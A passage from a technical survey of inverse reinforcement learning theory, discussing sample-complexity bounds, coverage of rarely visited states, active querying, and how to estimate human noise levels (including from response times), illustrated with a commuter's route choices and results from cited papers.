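All of this assumes that someone has written down the right d features. Belomestny and colleagues drop that assumption. Their learner first estimates the policy π from one long record of N steps, by maximum likelihood with an optional penalty for complexity. The rewards that would produce this policy all equal λ log π plus a shaping term with one free number v(s) per state. The learner picks the v that minimises the reward's average square, weighting each state and action by how often the person is in that state and takes that action.

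This *least-squares reward* is unique, so the learner has a definite target. The learner computes it from λ log π by orthogonal projection, which never increases the distance between two points. The error in the reward is therefore no larger than the error in λ log π.

If the set of policies has D′ parameters and includes the true policy, the squared error in the reward falls as D′τ/N, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps. The *mixing time* τ is roughly the number of steps after which the current situation no longer affects what happens. For a commuter who switches between long spells at home and at the office once every 100 days on average, τ is about 70 days under the theorem's definition, so 10,000 days of data provide only about as much information as 140 independent observations.

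Without a fixed number of parameters, the rate depends on how smoothly the action values vary with the state. For states described by q continuous variables and action values with smoothness b (b = 2 means, roughly, that slopes change at a limited rate), the squared error falls as

N^(−2b/(2b + q)),

again apart from logarithms. With b = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data when there is one state variable, 8 times as much with two and 128 times as much with ten. A short list of correct features keeps the factor at four.

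Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no method can improve on it. Their bound is for a slightly easier problem in which the learner already knows v. It also covers only environments in which every next state is possible after any action, which keeps the mixing time short.

These rates measure how fast the estimate approaches the least-squares reward, which is chosen by convention and may not be the person's real reward. For the commuter who splits 50/50 between staying and switching, the least-squares reward is zero everywhere, so the estimate approaches zero at the stated rate even if the leaving bonus is real.

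The weighting also makes some large errors look small. Suppose a commuter faces a single choice between two roads, prefers the ring road by five minutes with λ = 1, and takes the bridge on 0.7% of mornings. After 1,000 mornings, the standard error of the preference is about 0.39 minutes, but it counts as only 0.03 in the weighted average because nearly all the weight is on the ring road.

Computing the projection exactly requires knowing the transition probabilities and how often the person visits each state. So Belomestny and colleagues also analyse an estimator that uses only recorded steps. It approximates the transitions with a limited number of basis functions and uses a second, independent record to solve the resulting equations iteratively. The error bound has separate terms for the policy estimate, the approximation, the use of the estimated policy in the equations, and the iterative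 solution. One term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99. Using more basis functions reduces the approximation error but increases other constants, and the theorem doesn't show how to balance these effects.

### Confidence intervals for flexible models

Learning an entire reward function may be slow, but many questions can be answered with a single number, such as how much better one policy is than another or how behaviour would change if an option disappeared. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the error in such numbers can shrink as 1/√n even when the learner estimates the policy with a flexible machine-learning method that converges more slowly.

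The obvious approach of estimating the policy and plugging it into the formula for the quantity of interest produces biased results when the policy is estimated with a flexible method. Such methods smooth their estimates, which creates errors in the same direction on trip after trip. If the fitted probability is 85% for a road that the commuter takes on 88% of mornings, the average over many trips will also be too low.

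van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that compares the fitted probabilities with real choices in trajectories the learner didn't use for fitting. It weights each choice by its effect on the final number, so a systematic shortfall shows up as a non-zero average that the learner can add back. A second part of the correction does the same for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

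The remaining error depends on squares and products of estimation errors. If two of the estimates are each off by 0.1, the product of their errors is 0.01. The final estimate has an error of order 1/√n and valid confidence intervals if the policy error shrinks faster than 1/n^(1/4) and the relevant products shrink faster than 1/√n. No regular estimator has a smaller error in the limit under the same assumptions. By the smoothness formula above, the condition on the policy error requires b to be greater than q/2, so b = 2 is enough for two or three state variables but not for ten.

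van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with two state variables and four actions, repeating each experiment 300 times. They estimated the value of a fixed policy, and the value a person would get by adapting to a changed set of options. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, and how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Trajectories | Fixed policy, plug-in | Fixed policy, corrected | Interval contains truth | Adapting person, plug-in | Adapting person, corrected | Interval contains truth |
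|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 94% | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91% | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97% | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94% |

An error that shrinks as 1/√n should halve with four times as many trajectories. The corrected errors fall slightly more, by factors of 2.3 and 2.4, because some bias also disappears. The plug-in error for the fixed policy falls by a factor of only 1.3 because its bias rises from 0.046 to 0.082, even though its random part more than halves.

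### Economists' version of the same model

The method grew out of *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of economics that studies sequences of choices between distinct options. As van der Laan and colleagues explain, economists derive the soft-optimal formula by assuming that people always choose the best option, but that each option's value includes a random shock that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. If the shocks follow the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the soft-optimal model.

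In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to recover the differences in value between options from these probabilities. Researchers could then estimate preferences without re-solving the whole planning problem for every candidate. IRL uses the same relation, in the form of a log-ratio equation, to recover differences in action value.

van der Laan and colleagues applied their estimator to a study of illness and work based on a 1987 American survey. The record contains 731 episodes of illness and 5,356 days, and on each day the person either worked or stayed at home, and either saw a doctor or didn't. The researchers set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and λ to 1. Here is the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor, on the first day of illness:

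| Assumed discount factor | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

Halving the width of the first interval would take about 2,900 episodes, but it would not reduce the larger uncertainty, which comes from the discount factor. The intervals cover only sampling error, and changing the assumed discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99 moves the estimate well outside the first interval.

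The forecasts vary less with the discount factor. If people couldn't see a doctor in the first three days of an illness, the estimated number of visits, with later visits discounted, would fall by 0.23 under all three discount factors. A second application looked at the contraceptive choices that Hotz and Miller had studied. Removing sterilisation as an option had almost no effect on expected births, because most of the couples affected would switch to temporary contraception.

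Oddly, removing an option raised the estimated value of people's behaviour in both applications. At a discount factor of 0.90, the gain from restricting doctor's visits was 0.38 (interval 0.31 to 0.46). The calculation counts the inferred rewards but leaves out the entropy bonus, which in the economists' account is the average shock of the option the person chooses. If the noise consists of mistakes, the restriction prevents some of them, and the gain may be real. But if the noise stands for private reasons, such as a frightening symptom that the survey didn't record, the restriction stops people from acting on them. Once the shocks count towards the value, removing an option can never increase it. Both accounts imply the same choice probabilities, so a larger survey would narrow the interval around 0.38 without showing whether people had gained or lost.

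## How much depends on which situations are observed?

The rates above are stated in terms of the number of trajectories, but a thousand recordings of the same drive show choices only at the junctions on that drive. *Coverage* is how often the recorded trajectories visit each state that matters. A preference that affects choices only in an unvisited state cannot be learned from the data, and more trajectories help only if some of them reach that state.

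### The tunnel nobody takes

Suppose the commuter can also reach the office through a tunnel, which they find ten minutes worse than the ring road. If these are the only two routes and λ = 1, they take the tunnel about once in 22,000 mornings, or once in 88 years of commuting. The tunnel leads to a junction where they would much rather follow the river than drive past the hospital, but the learner will almost certainly never see them make that choice. If the ring road closes for a month, the learner can't predict which way they will go after the tunnel.

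An unbroken run of the same choice sets only a lower limit on the strength of a preference. After 1,000 mornings without a tunnel trip, the learner can be 95% confident that the commuter finds the tunnel at least 5.8 minutes worse than the ring road. But someone who finds it ten minutes worse and someone who is terrified of tunnels will probably produce the same 1,000 mornings. The learner also can't tell from this record whether the commuter dislikes the tunnel itself or something beyond it.

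Competent people rarely encounter most of the situations they fear. Good drivers, for example, rarely skid, so recordings of their driving contain very little evidence of what they would give up to get out of a skid.

### Seeing every state at least once

How many trajectories does it take to see every state that the person ever reaches? The answer follows from the bound S(1 − p)^N on the chance that N independent trajectories miss at least one of S reachable states, where p is the smallest chance that a trajectory visits any given state. All N trajectories miss a particular state with probability at most (1 − p)^N, and adding this up over the states gives the bound. Since (1 − p)^N is at most exp(−pN), the risk is no more than δ once

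N ≥ log(S/δ)/p.

With 100 states, p = 0.01 and a 5% risk, the bound is about 760 trajectories. It depends largely on the rarest state. Multiplying the number of states by 100 while keeping p the same raises the bound by only 60%, but halving p doubles it. If the rarest state is the far end of the commuter's tunnel, the bound is about 167,000 mornings.

One visit per state is enough if the person is perfect and always takes the same action in the same state. A noisy person's action on one visit may be a mistake, so the learner has to estimate probabilities. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a sufficient number of trajectories for a soft-optimal person:

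N ≥ (log²(4SA/δ)/p) × 16/(ε²π_min).

Here A is the number of actions, ε is the error allowed in the logarithm of each action's probability, and π_min is a known lower limit on those probabilities. With two actions, ε = 0.1, π_min = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the formula gives 150 million trajectories.

The constants are very conservative. By the usual standard-error formula, about 900 visits to a state are enough to estimate the logarithm of a 10% probability with a standard error of 0.1. If one trajectory in 100 visits that state, this takes about 90,000 trajectories, still more than 100 times as many as for the perfect person.

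### Averaging over what remains unknown

The formula above comes from a paper on a different problem: what a learner should do in a new environment when many reward functions fit the old data. The paper proposes planning with the average of those reward functions, which it calls the *centroid*.

Averaging over the candidate rewards requires a rule for weighting them. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally gives some policies more total weight than others, because they are optimal under a larger share of those rewards. The paper instead limits the values of states and how much worse one action can be than another, and proves that every deterministic policy then gets the same total weight.

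For a soft-optimal person, the average reward, or centroid, is log π(a | s) up to rescaling, which is the reward with every free number v(s) set to zero. For a perfect person, the centroid assigns 1 to the action they take in each visited state, 0 to the other actions there, and 1/A to every action in an unvisited state. The 760 trajectories in the example are enough to recover the perfect person's centroid exactly with 95% probability.

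The average is a way of hedging, and it can be a poor guide to what the person wants. With two actions, every unvisited state gets a reward of ½, including any the person avoided because it was dangerous. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers reversed the arrow actions, so that "right" moved left. Planning with the centroid then produced policies that tried to repeat the person's old actions. Those policies suit someone who likes choosing "right", but not someone who wanted to reach the right-hand side of the grid.

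### One exception in a thousand junctions

Many theoretical papers estimate the *feasible set*, which contains all the reward functions under which the person's behaviour is optimal, instead of choosing one of them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that estimating this set can require at least as many observations of the person as there are states, even when the unknown reward is a single number.

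Their proof uses a simple problem. In driving terms, each trip is one turn at one of 1,000 junctions. Turning left earns θ, which is the same at every junction and lies between −1 and 1, and turning right earns nothing. If a perfect person turns left everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If they turn left at 999 junctions and right at the last one, they must be indifferent, so θ is exactly 0. A learner who has seen 999 left turns at 999 different junctions still can't tell which case holds.

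Lazzati and colleagues prove the same result for an imperfect person whose average loss lies in a known range. But the problem disappears under the noisily rational model, because every junction provides information about the same θ. The learner can pool this information, so one right turn in 1,000 barely changes the estimate. This is why the rates for linear rewards can depend on the number of features but not on the number of states.

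Lazzati and colleagues respond to their negative result by replacing the yes-or-no test with a score. For a candidate reward r, the score is

J*(r) − J^π(r),

where J*(r) is the most that anyone could expect to collect under r and J^π(r) is what the person's actual policy collects. A score of zero means that r is in the feasible set, and a small score means that r is nearly compatible with the behaviour.

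Their example is someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. Neither is in the feasible set, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1. In the junction problem, if every junction is equally likely, a driver with θ = 1 who turns the wrong way at one junction in 1,000 loses only 0.001 per trip on average, so the learner no longer has to find that junction.

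To estimate J^π(r), the learner adds up the candidate's rewards along each recorded trajectory and takes the average. For K candidates and trajectories of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2H²/ε²) log(4K/δ).

With ten steps, a tolerated error of 1 and a 5% risk, this is about 880 trajectories for one candidate and 2,260 for a thousand. This count doesn't depend on the number of states. A learner with a complete map can calculate J*(r). Without a map, it also has to explore the environment, and the amount of exploration grows with the number of states unless the transition probabilities have a simple structure.

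The disadvantage of the score is lost information. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake also scores 0.01. If the shop runs out of muffins, the learner can't determine what to offer instead.

### When nobody has mapped the side street

Poor coverage can also leave the learner unsure how the environment works. Suppose the commuter always drives past a side street, and the learner has only the recordings and no map. The street may lead to a park or rejoin the main road, so the learner can't tell whether the commuter's behaviour is compatible with a reward of 1 for reaching the park. The commuter gives up that reward on every trip if the street leads to the park, but gives up nothing if it doesn't.

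Lazzati and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that even infinitely many trajectories may not determine the score. They therefore calculate the lowest and highest scores over all the maps that fit the recordings. The number of trajectories sufficient to estimate these two limits grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the recordings can contain.

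The first lower bounds in the field were about learning the environment too. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a number of observations of order n² log(nk) is enough to find a suitable reward with n states and k actions. Two years later, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they proved that some problems need a number of order n log n. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that estimating the feasible set to within ε takes a number of samples of order

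(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S),

and that sampling every state, action and time step equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. In the hard cases behind both lower bounds, the learner already knows what the person does and is uncertain only about where actions lead. So these bounds don't measure how hard it is to separate a preference from noise.

### Choosing where to watch

If people avoid the informative states, the learner could ask them to start there. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that picks the starting state of each demonstration. They point out that ordinary recordings may contain few of the risky situations in which we most want an AI system to be reliable. In a driving simulator, the learner can start the driver in one of these situations.

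The model assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that the learner knows the noise level, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions, asks for a demonstration, updates, and chooses the next starting state. It aims for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) policy, which is one that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, falls short of the best possible by less than ε. The tolerance ε can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With λ = 1 and a gap of 0.1 minutes between two roads, finding the better one with a 1% risk of error takes 2,200 choices, but a wrong guess adds only six seconds to each trip.

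A person's next action can be hard to predict either because the learner has not yet inferred their preference or because they have none. A method that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023 queries the state where the next action is hardest to predict, whatever the reason. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the simulated person always picks among them at random. The 2023 method queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

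PAC-EIG, the method that Bajgar and colleagues propose instead, looks for possible mistakes in the learner's own plan:

1. In each state, the learner plans to take the action that is most likely to be the best one.
2. It compares the planned action with each alternative. The plan is "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if it is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. The learner isn't sure which label applies, but each reward function in its posterior implies an answer.
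3. For each possible starting state, it simulates demonstrations and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the labels, on average. It then asks for a real demonstration from the state with the largest expected reduction.

In the jail, the learner already knows that every plan is correct, so it has no reason to ask.

The guarantee comes from comparing two amounts of information. While no policy meets the PAC standard, there is always a state where the planned action has a reasonable chance of being best and some chance of being clearly worse than an alternative. A noisy person would behave differently in these two cases. Watching them choose once in that state therefore provides, on average, at least

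δ(1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/λ))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

units of information about the labels. The learner's initial uncertainty about all the labels is at most SA(A − 1) log 3. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries:

4 log 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/λ))²).

For small ε, this bound grows as λ²/ε², just as the number of repetitions does when a person faces a single choice. The bound is far too loose to predict how many queries the learner will need. For 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion queries, but in simulations with these settings, a variant of the method met the standard within 50. The theorem does establish that the learner can't get stuck the way the 2023 method did.

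Those simulations used a 10 × 10 grid with a random reward on every square. Each query asked for a single action, and the final policy had to work from only two starting squares. The successful variant, which gives more weight to states that the learner's policy would visit often, reached an optimal policy by query 50. The unweighted version, the one the theorem covers, did clearly worse. It performed about as well as ActiveVaR, a 2018 method that asks about states where the learner's policy might plausibly lose the most.

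In the grid with the jail, the learner had to find out how much the person minded mud, water and lava. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 randomly generated runs, and so did a version that seeks information about the reward itself. On an 8 × 8 grid where the policy had to work from every square, both beat the older methods except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. So the gain over the best earlier method appeared where the learner could ignore the many squares that didn't matter. The simulated people also followed the learner's behavioural model exactly, with a noise level the learner knew, which won't be true of any real driver.

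### More trajectories, longer ones or new starting points?

If a state has the same small chance of coming up at every step, regardless of what happened before, ten recordings of 100 steps cover it as well as 1,000 recordings of one step. In a commute, the chance depends on what has already happened. A commuter who is on the ring road won't reach the tunnel by driving on, and any recording after they arrive at the office shows only a parked car.

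Longer demonstrations can still be useful. A five-step demonstration contains at least as much information as its first action alone, and Bajgar and colleagues think people find it more natural to drive for a while than to label a series of unrelated snapshots. Their bound doesn't improve with demonstration length, however, because some environments end after one step.

Changing the starting point can make a much bigger difference. The table uses the missed-state bound for 100 states, the rarest of which is the far end of the tunnel.

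| Where trajectories start | Chance of visiting the rarest state | Trajectories to see every state, with a 5% risk of missing one |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 1 in 22,000 | 167,000 |
| In a state picked at random | At least 1 in 100 | 760 |
| In each state in turn | Certain, once per round | 100 (no risk) |

If a person's choices are noisy, the learner has to observe each junction more than once. If the commuter has a one-minute preference at every junction and λ = 1, finding its direction with a 1% risk of error takes 23 choices per junction, or 2,300 in all. A two-minute preference takes only seven choices, so a learner that uses earlier answers to choose its next question can move on sooner.

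Even one rarely reached junction can greatly increase the number of ordinary recordings needed. Suppose the tunnel is only five minutes worse than the ring road, so the commuter takes it on 0.7% of mornings, and at the junction beyond it the commuter prefers one option by one minute. Collecting 23 choices at that junction takes about 3,400 ordinary mornings, or 23 if the commuter agrees to start at the tunnel exit.

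Those 23 choices may not be typical, though. Someone who never drives in that part of town may hesitate or misread the signs, and so choose more randomly than on their usual route. If the learner assumes the usual noise level, it will underestimate how much the commuter prefers the river.

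## Can the learner also find out how noisy the person is?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the learner knows the noise level λ. In the noisily rational model, a learner that doesn't know λ cannot estimate it from the same record as the rewards, however long the record is. Repeated observations of a single choice reveal only the ratio θ = Δ/λ, and whole trajectories also reveal the rewards only relative to λ.

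Doubling every reward and λ together leaves the policy unchanged. If every Q also doubles, the exponentials in the soft value stay the same and the λ in front of the logarithm doubles V. The doubled values therefore solve the new equations, and every ratio Q/λ is the same as before. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling the rewards doubles Q*, so Q*/λ is also unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the "right" noise level is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

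### Half the preference or twice the noise

Suppose the commuter takes the ring road on 73% of mornings and 62% of evenings. Then θ is about 1 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. This could mean that the ring road is better by one minute in the morning and half a minute in the evening, with λ = 1 throughout, or that it is better by one minute both times and the commuter is twice as noisy in the evening.

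The difference affects which trip is better to help with. Suppose the noise consists of mistakes, and a navigation app can prevent them on only one of the two trips. Preventing them in the morning saves an average of 0.27 minutes a day. Preventing them in the evening saves an average of 0.19 minutes if the preference is weaker, but 0.38 if the commuter is noisier.

If the learner assumes that λ is the same at both times of day, it can conclude that the evening preference is half as strong. It can't check that assumption from the two percentages, and even with it, the learner can't work out either preference in minutes.

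The learner can do better with an item of known value. Suppose a sign on some evenings announces a one-minute delay on the ring road. If the commuter has a half-minute preference for the ring road and λ = 1, they will take it on 38% of those evenings. If they have a one-minute preference and λ = 2, the delay cancels the preference and they will take it on 50%. About 150 such evenings would measure the share with a standard error of four percentage points, a third of the 12-point difference between the two cases. This assumes that the commuter reads the sign, believes it and minds a minute of delay as much as any other minute.

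### Response times

The people in Xing's data answered faster when the gap was large, so response times are a second kind of evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up at a rate u, the strength of the preference, plus random fluctuations. The person decides when the total reaches a for one option or −a for the other. The threshold a measures caution. The model implies

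P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2au)), average decision time = (a/u) tanh(au).

The first formula is the noisily rational model with λ = 1/(2a), so a more cautious person (larger a) is slower and less noisy. From choices alone, the learner can infer only the product au. If the better option counts as 1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average time gives the ratio u/a. The learner can then solve for u and a from the two.

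For the commuter, let a = 1 and u = 0.5 in the morning, which gives the 73% and an average decision time of 0.92 units. The average time rises to 0.98 if the preference is half as strong in the evening, but falls to 0.24 if the commuter is instead half as cautious. So if a morning decision takes four seconds on average, an evening one should take 4.2 seconds if the preference is weaker and 1.1 seconds if the commuter is less cautious.

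This works only if the random fluctuations are equally strong at both times. Suppose the commuter is tired in the evening, and the variance of the fluctuations doubles while preference and caution stay the same. The share is again 62%, but the average time is 0.49. A learner that assumes the variance is unchanged will conclude that preference and caution have both fallen by about 30%. Using response times therefore still requires an assumption, about the process that produces λ instead of λ itself, though it may be easier to defend.

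Even when caution is known, response times add a lot of information about strong preferences. At θ = 5, measuring θ with a standard error of 0.1 takes 15,000 choices. If the learner also records response times, it takes about 1,000, by the formulas that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) derive in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. At θ = 10, it takes 2.2 million choices without response times and 2,000 with them. The number of choices needed grows exponentially with the strength of the preference if the learner sees only choices, but linearly if it also sees response times, because even a person who never errs decides faster when the preference is stronger. If caution is unknown, their method recovers the rewards only up to a scale factor set by caution.

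Other work makes weaker assumptions about how people decide. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) requires only that the ratio of average choice to average response time follow some known formula. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times can help predict how a person ranks new options if the noise is symmetric, but that predicting relative choice probabilities for those options takes stricter assumptions. These methods suit choices on a screen better than recorded drives, which seldom show when the driver started to decide.

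The learner could also ask people how confident they are. Sawarni and colleagues point out that this requires more effort from users and complicates the interface. It also adds an unknown scale, since one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain".

### When the noise level doesn't matter

A learner that only needs to rank the options does not need to know λ. With unlimited data, a wrong λ only rescales the inferred rewards, and rescaling does not change the order of any policies. Skalse and Abate therefore ignore scale when they measure the distance between two reward functions.

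The learner can find the best policy despite much worse errors. Skalse and Abate consider everyone who takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each state most often. This includes Boltzmann-rational people at any noise level, even one that changes from junction to junction. If a learner fits the Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong λ to such a person's exact policy, it will still give the highest value in each state to the action the person takes most often, so it will find the right best policy. The class excludes soft-optimal people, who may most often take a worse road because it leads to more options.

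The scale matters again when the learner has to compare the rewards with something outside the record, such as a toll in euros. It also matters when the noise level differs between situations and the learner has to weigh one situation against another, as with the app that can help on only one trip.

With a short record, the learner may get even the ranking wrong. Suppose it knows that one road is two minutes better but doesn't know which. The commuter's real noise level, λ, is 4, so they choose the better road on 62% of mornings. After five mornings, there is a 28% chance that they will have chosen the worse road more often. If they chose it three times out of five, a learner that assumes λ = 4 will be 62% sure of the wrong answer, while one that assumes λ = 1 will be 88% sure and may stop observing the commuter.

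### Ghosal and colleagues: measuring the noise level first

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what a learner gains by measuring λ. Earlier work usually set λ to 1 or another constant for every kind of feedback. In their method, the person first pursues a reward function that the learner already knows. The learner finds the λ that best explains the person's choices, then uses that value to infer unknown rewards.

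The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid with squares of four colours, each colour carrying its own reward. All reward functions had the same overall size, which is what gave λ a definite meaning. The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations, in which they moved through the grid themselves;
- comparisons, in which they chose the better of two trajectories;
- stops, in which they chose when to halt a robot on its planned route.

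For each kind, the learner measured λ from 20 pieces of feedback on four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from only five pieces. It performed about as well as it did with the true λ. When people were much noisier than the default of λ = 1, the learner that kept the default did clearly worse. Overestimating the noise harmed the resulting plans much less.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry by showing how strongly one mistake can count against the true reward function. That function gives a choice a probability of at most exp(−loss/λ), where the loss is how much worse the choice is than the best one. For a five-minute mistake, that is 0.7% at an assumed λ of 1 and 0.005% at 0.5. A learner that assumes too little noise will therefore search for another reward function under which the choice was sensible.

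They also state that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever λ the learner assumes. This is wrong in general, because the proof leaves out how the denominator of the choice formula depends on the reward. Suppose a commuter always takes the ring road because it is two minutes better. At any λ above zero, an eight-minute preference fits those choices better than the true two-minute one. The simulations show a trace of this problem. In the longer 2022 version of the paper, assuming too much noise hardly affected plan quality but increased the error in the rewards. Their advice to err on the side of assuming too much noise is reasonable for a learner that has to act, but weaker for one that has to report how much a person cares.

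Fitting the noise level λ also helped with some people whose errors were systematic. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and fixated on intense rewards, the plans lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with the default λ, 11% with a fitted λ, and 5% with a correct model of the biases. Fitting λ didn't help with over-optimistic people. It can also hide a bias, such as procrastination, because the bias may be counted as noise.

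Seven people took part in the user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, and the researchers measured λ on four of them and used it to infer the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by advancing the grid six steps a second, so that anyone who didn't press a key kept sliding. Measuring λ improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The gain was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). However, seven people is a small sample, and repeated trials by the same person aren't independent.

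The best kind of feedback to use depends on λ, even when the interface doesn't affect λ. Demonstrations were the most informative kind when people made few mistakes, but comparisons were better when people were very noisy. In a demonstration, the person can choose from everything, so a precise person goes straight to what they care about, while a noisy one will often do something that reveals little. A comparison allows only two answers, and the learner can pick a pair that separates its leading hypotheses. In a small example worked out in the longer version, the advantage switches at about λ = 1.

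So a learner with the wrong λ may ask for the wrong type of feedback. In one simulation, λ was 10 for demonstrations, 0.1 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Using the right values to choose questions was particularly important here, because a learner that assumed λ = 1 throughout underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. When the learner instead assumed λ = 0.1 for everything but people were actually much noisier, using the right values to interpret the answers became more important.

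The calibration step is the weak point. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a known goal may be difficult outside a laboratory. Even where it is easy, people may be more or less careful when collecting points on a screen than when pursuing their own goals, yet the method uses the λ measured in the first setting, unchanged, in the second.

### Noise that changes from one choice to the next

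Later work has kept separate noise levels for different kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the comparison to six kinds, and *MAVRL* (2026) simulates demonstrations and comparisons with a λ for each. But λ can also vary within one kind. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, review studies that adjust it for the person's expertise or the difficulty of the question, and note that people reason less well under time pressure. (A varying λ allows for more mistakes even when the gap in value is the same.)

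How noisy a person looks can also depend on their experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people as choosing according to their current estimate of the rewards, with an average error that shrinks over time. A commuter in a new city would look noisy at first, so their early choices should count for less.

Using one λ for a mixture underestimates how often the person makes large mistakes. Suppose the ring road is two minutes better and the commuter has λ = 0.5 on alert mornings and λ = 4 on tired ones, in equal numbers. They take the ring road 80% of the time, which a single λ of about 1.4 would explain. That value predicts that they will choose a road that is ten minutes worse about once in 1,100 mornings, but they will actually do so about once in 26. A learner that assumes a single λ may wrongly infer from these frequent large mistakes that the commuter likes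 the slow road.

Horter and colleagues set λ separately for every judgement. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare answers from a language model and a reward model learns from the comparisons. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each judgement, and the method raises λ when that likelihood is high.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, using simulated judgements in which the biased answer won three times out of four. After training with λ = 1 for every judgement, the model gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With a separate λ for each judgement it reached 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before training. Other fixed values did no better than λ = 1, as expected, because changing the weight of every judgement equally can't overturn a three-to-one majority. A weight of 0.1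 for the biased judgements and 0.9 for the others can overturn it, since 3 × 0.1 is less than 0.9.

The information that reverses the majority has to come from outside the choices, here from the second model. For the 21 biases that model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, training with varying λ raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The result shows that a good detector of biased judgements is valuable, but not that a learner can discover from the choices alone which ones to distrust.

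### Too many similar routes

A person can also look noisy, or seem to have preferences they don't have, because the learner has miscounted the options. Suppose two equally good routes go around an obstacle, one on each side. In a standard model of choice among whole trajectories, adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the left-hand route's predicted share from 50% to 25%. Changing λ can't fix this, because four equally good routes get 25% each at any noise level.

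*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) used an online study to test whether people behave this way. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. Other participants saw three similar routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left, whereas the standard model predicted 23%. That group had only 37 people, so the true share could easily be anywhere between 25% and 57%, but 23% is still a poor fit.

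A learner using the standard model would wrongly infer that people prefer the left-hand route by 0.73λ, because each right-hand route got about 20% of the choices. People showed no such preference in the two-route trial.

The correction divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories that resemble it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)/λ) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where ξ is a trajectory, r(ξ) its total reward, and the sum runs over all the available trajectories ξ′. The similarity s is largest for trajectories with identical features and falls towards zero as their features differ more. Three near-copies then have a third of the weight each, and the left-hand route keeps its 47.5%. A bandwidth sets how quickly similarity falls off. If it is tiny, every route counts as distinct and the standard model returns, while if it is huge, all routes count as copies of each other.

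Bobu and colleagues also show that miscounting distorts inference. The standard model learns too little from a demonstrated route with many similar alternatives, because the alternatives take up much of the probability, and too much from a route with few. In simulations, the corrected model inferred rewards better than the standard model when the simulated people followed the corrected formula, and worse when they followed the standard one, so the case for the correction depends on how people really choose.

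In another test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers measured how much the inferences changed when they drew a different random sample of alternative trajectories. For single demonstrations, the corrected model was more consistent when the samples had up to 100 trajectories, and the two models were about equally consistent with 300 or more. Consistency is useful in practice, but consistent inferences can still be wrong.

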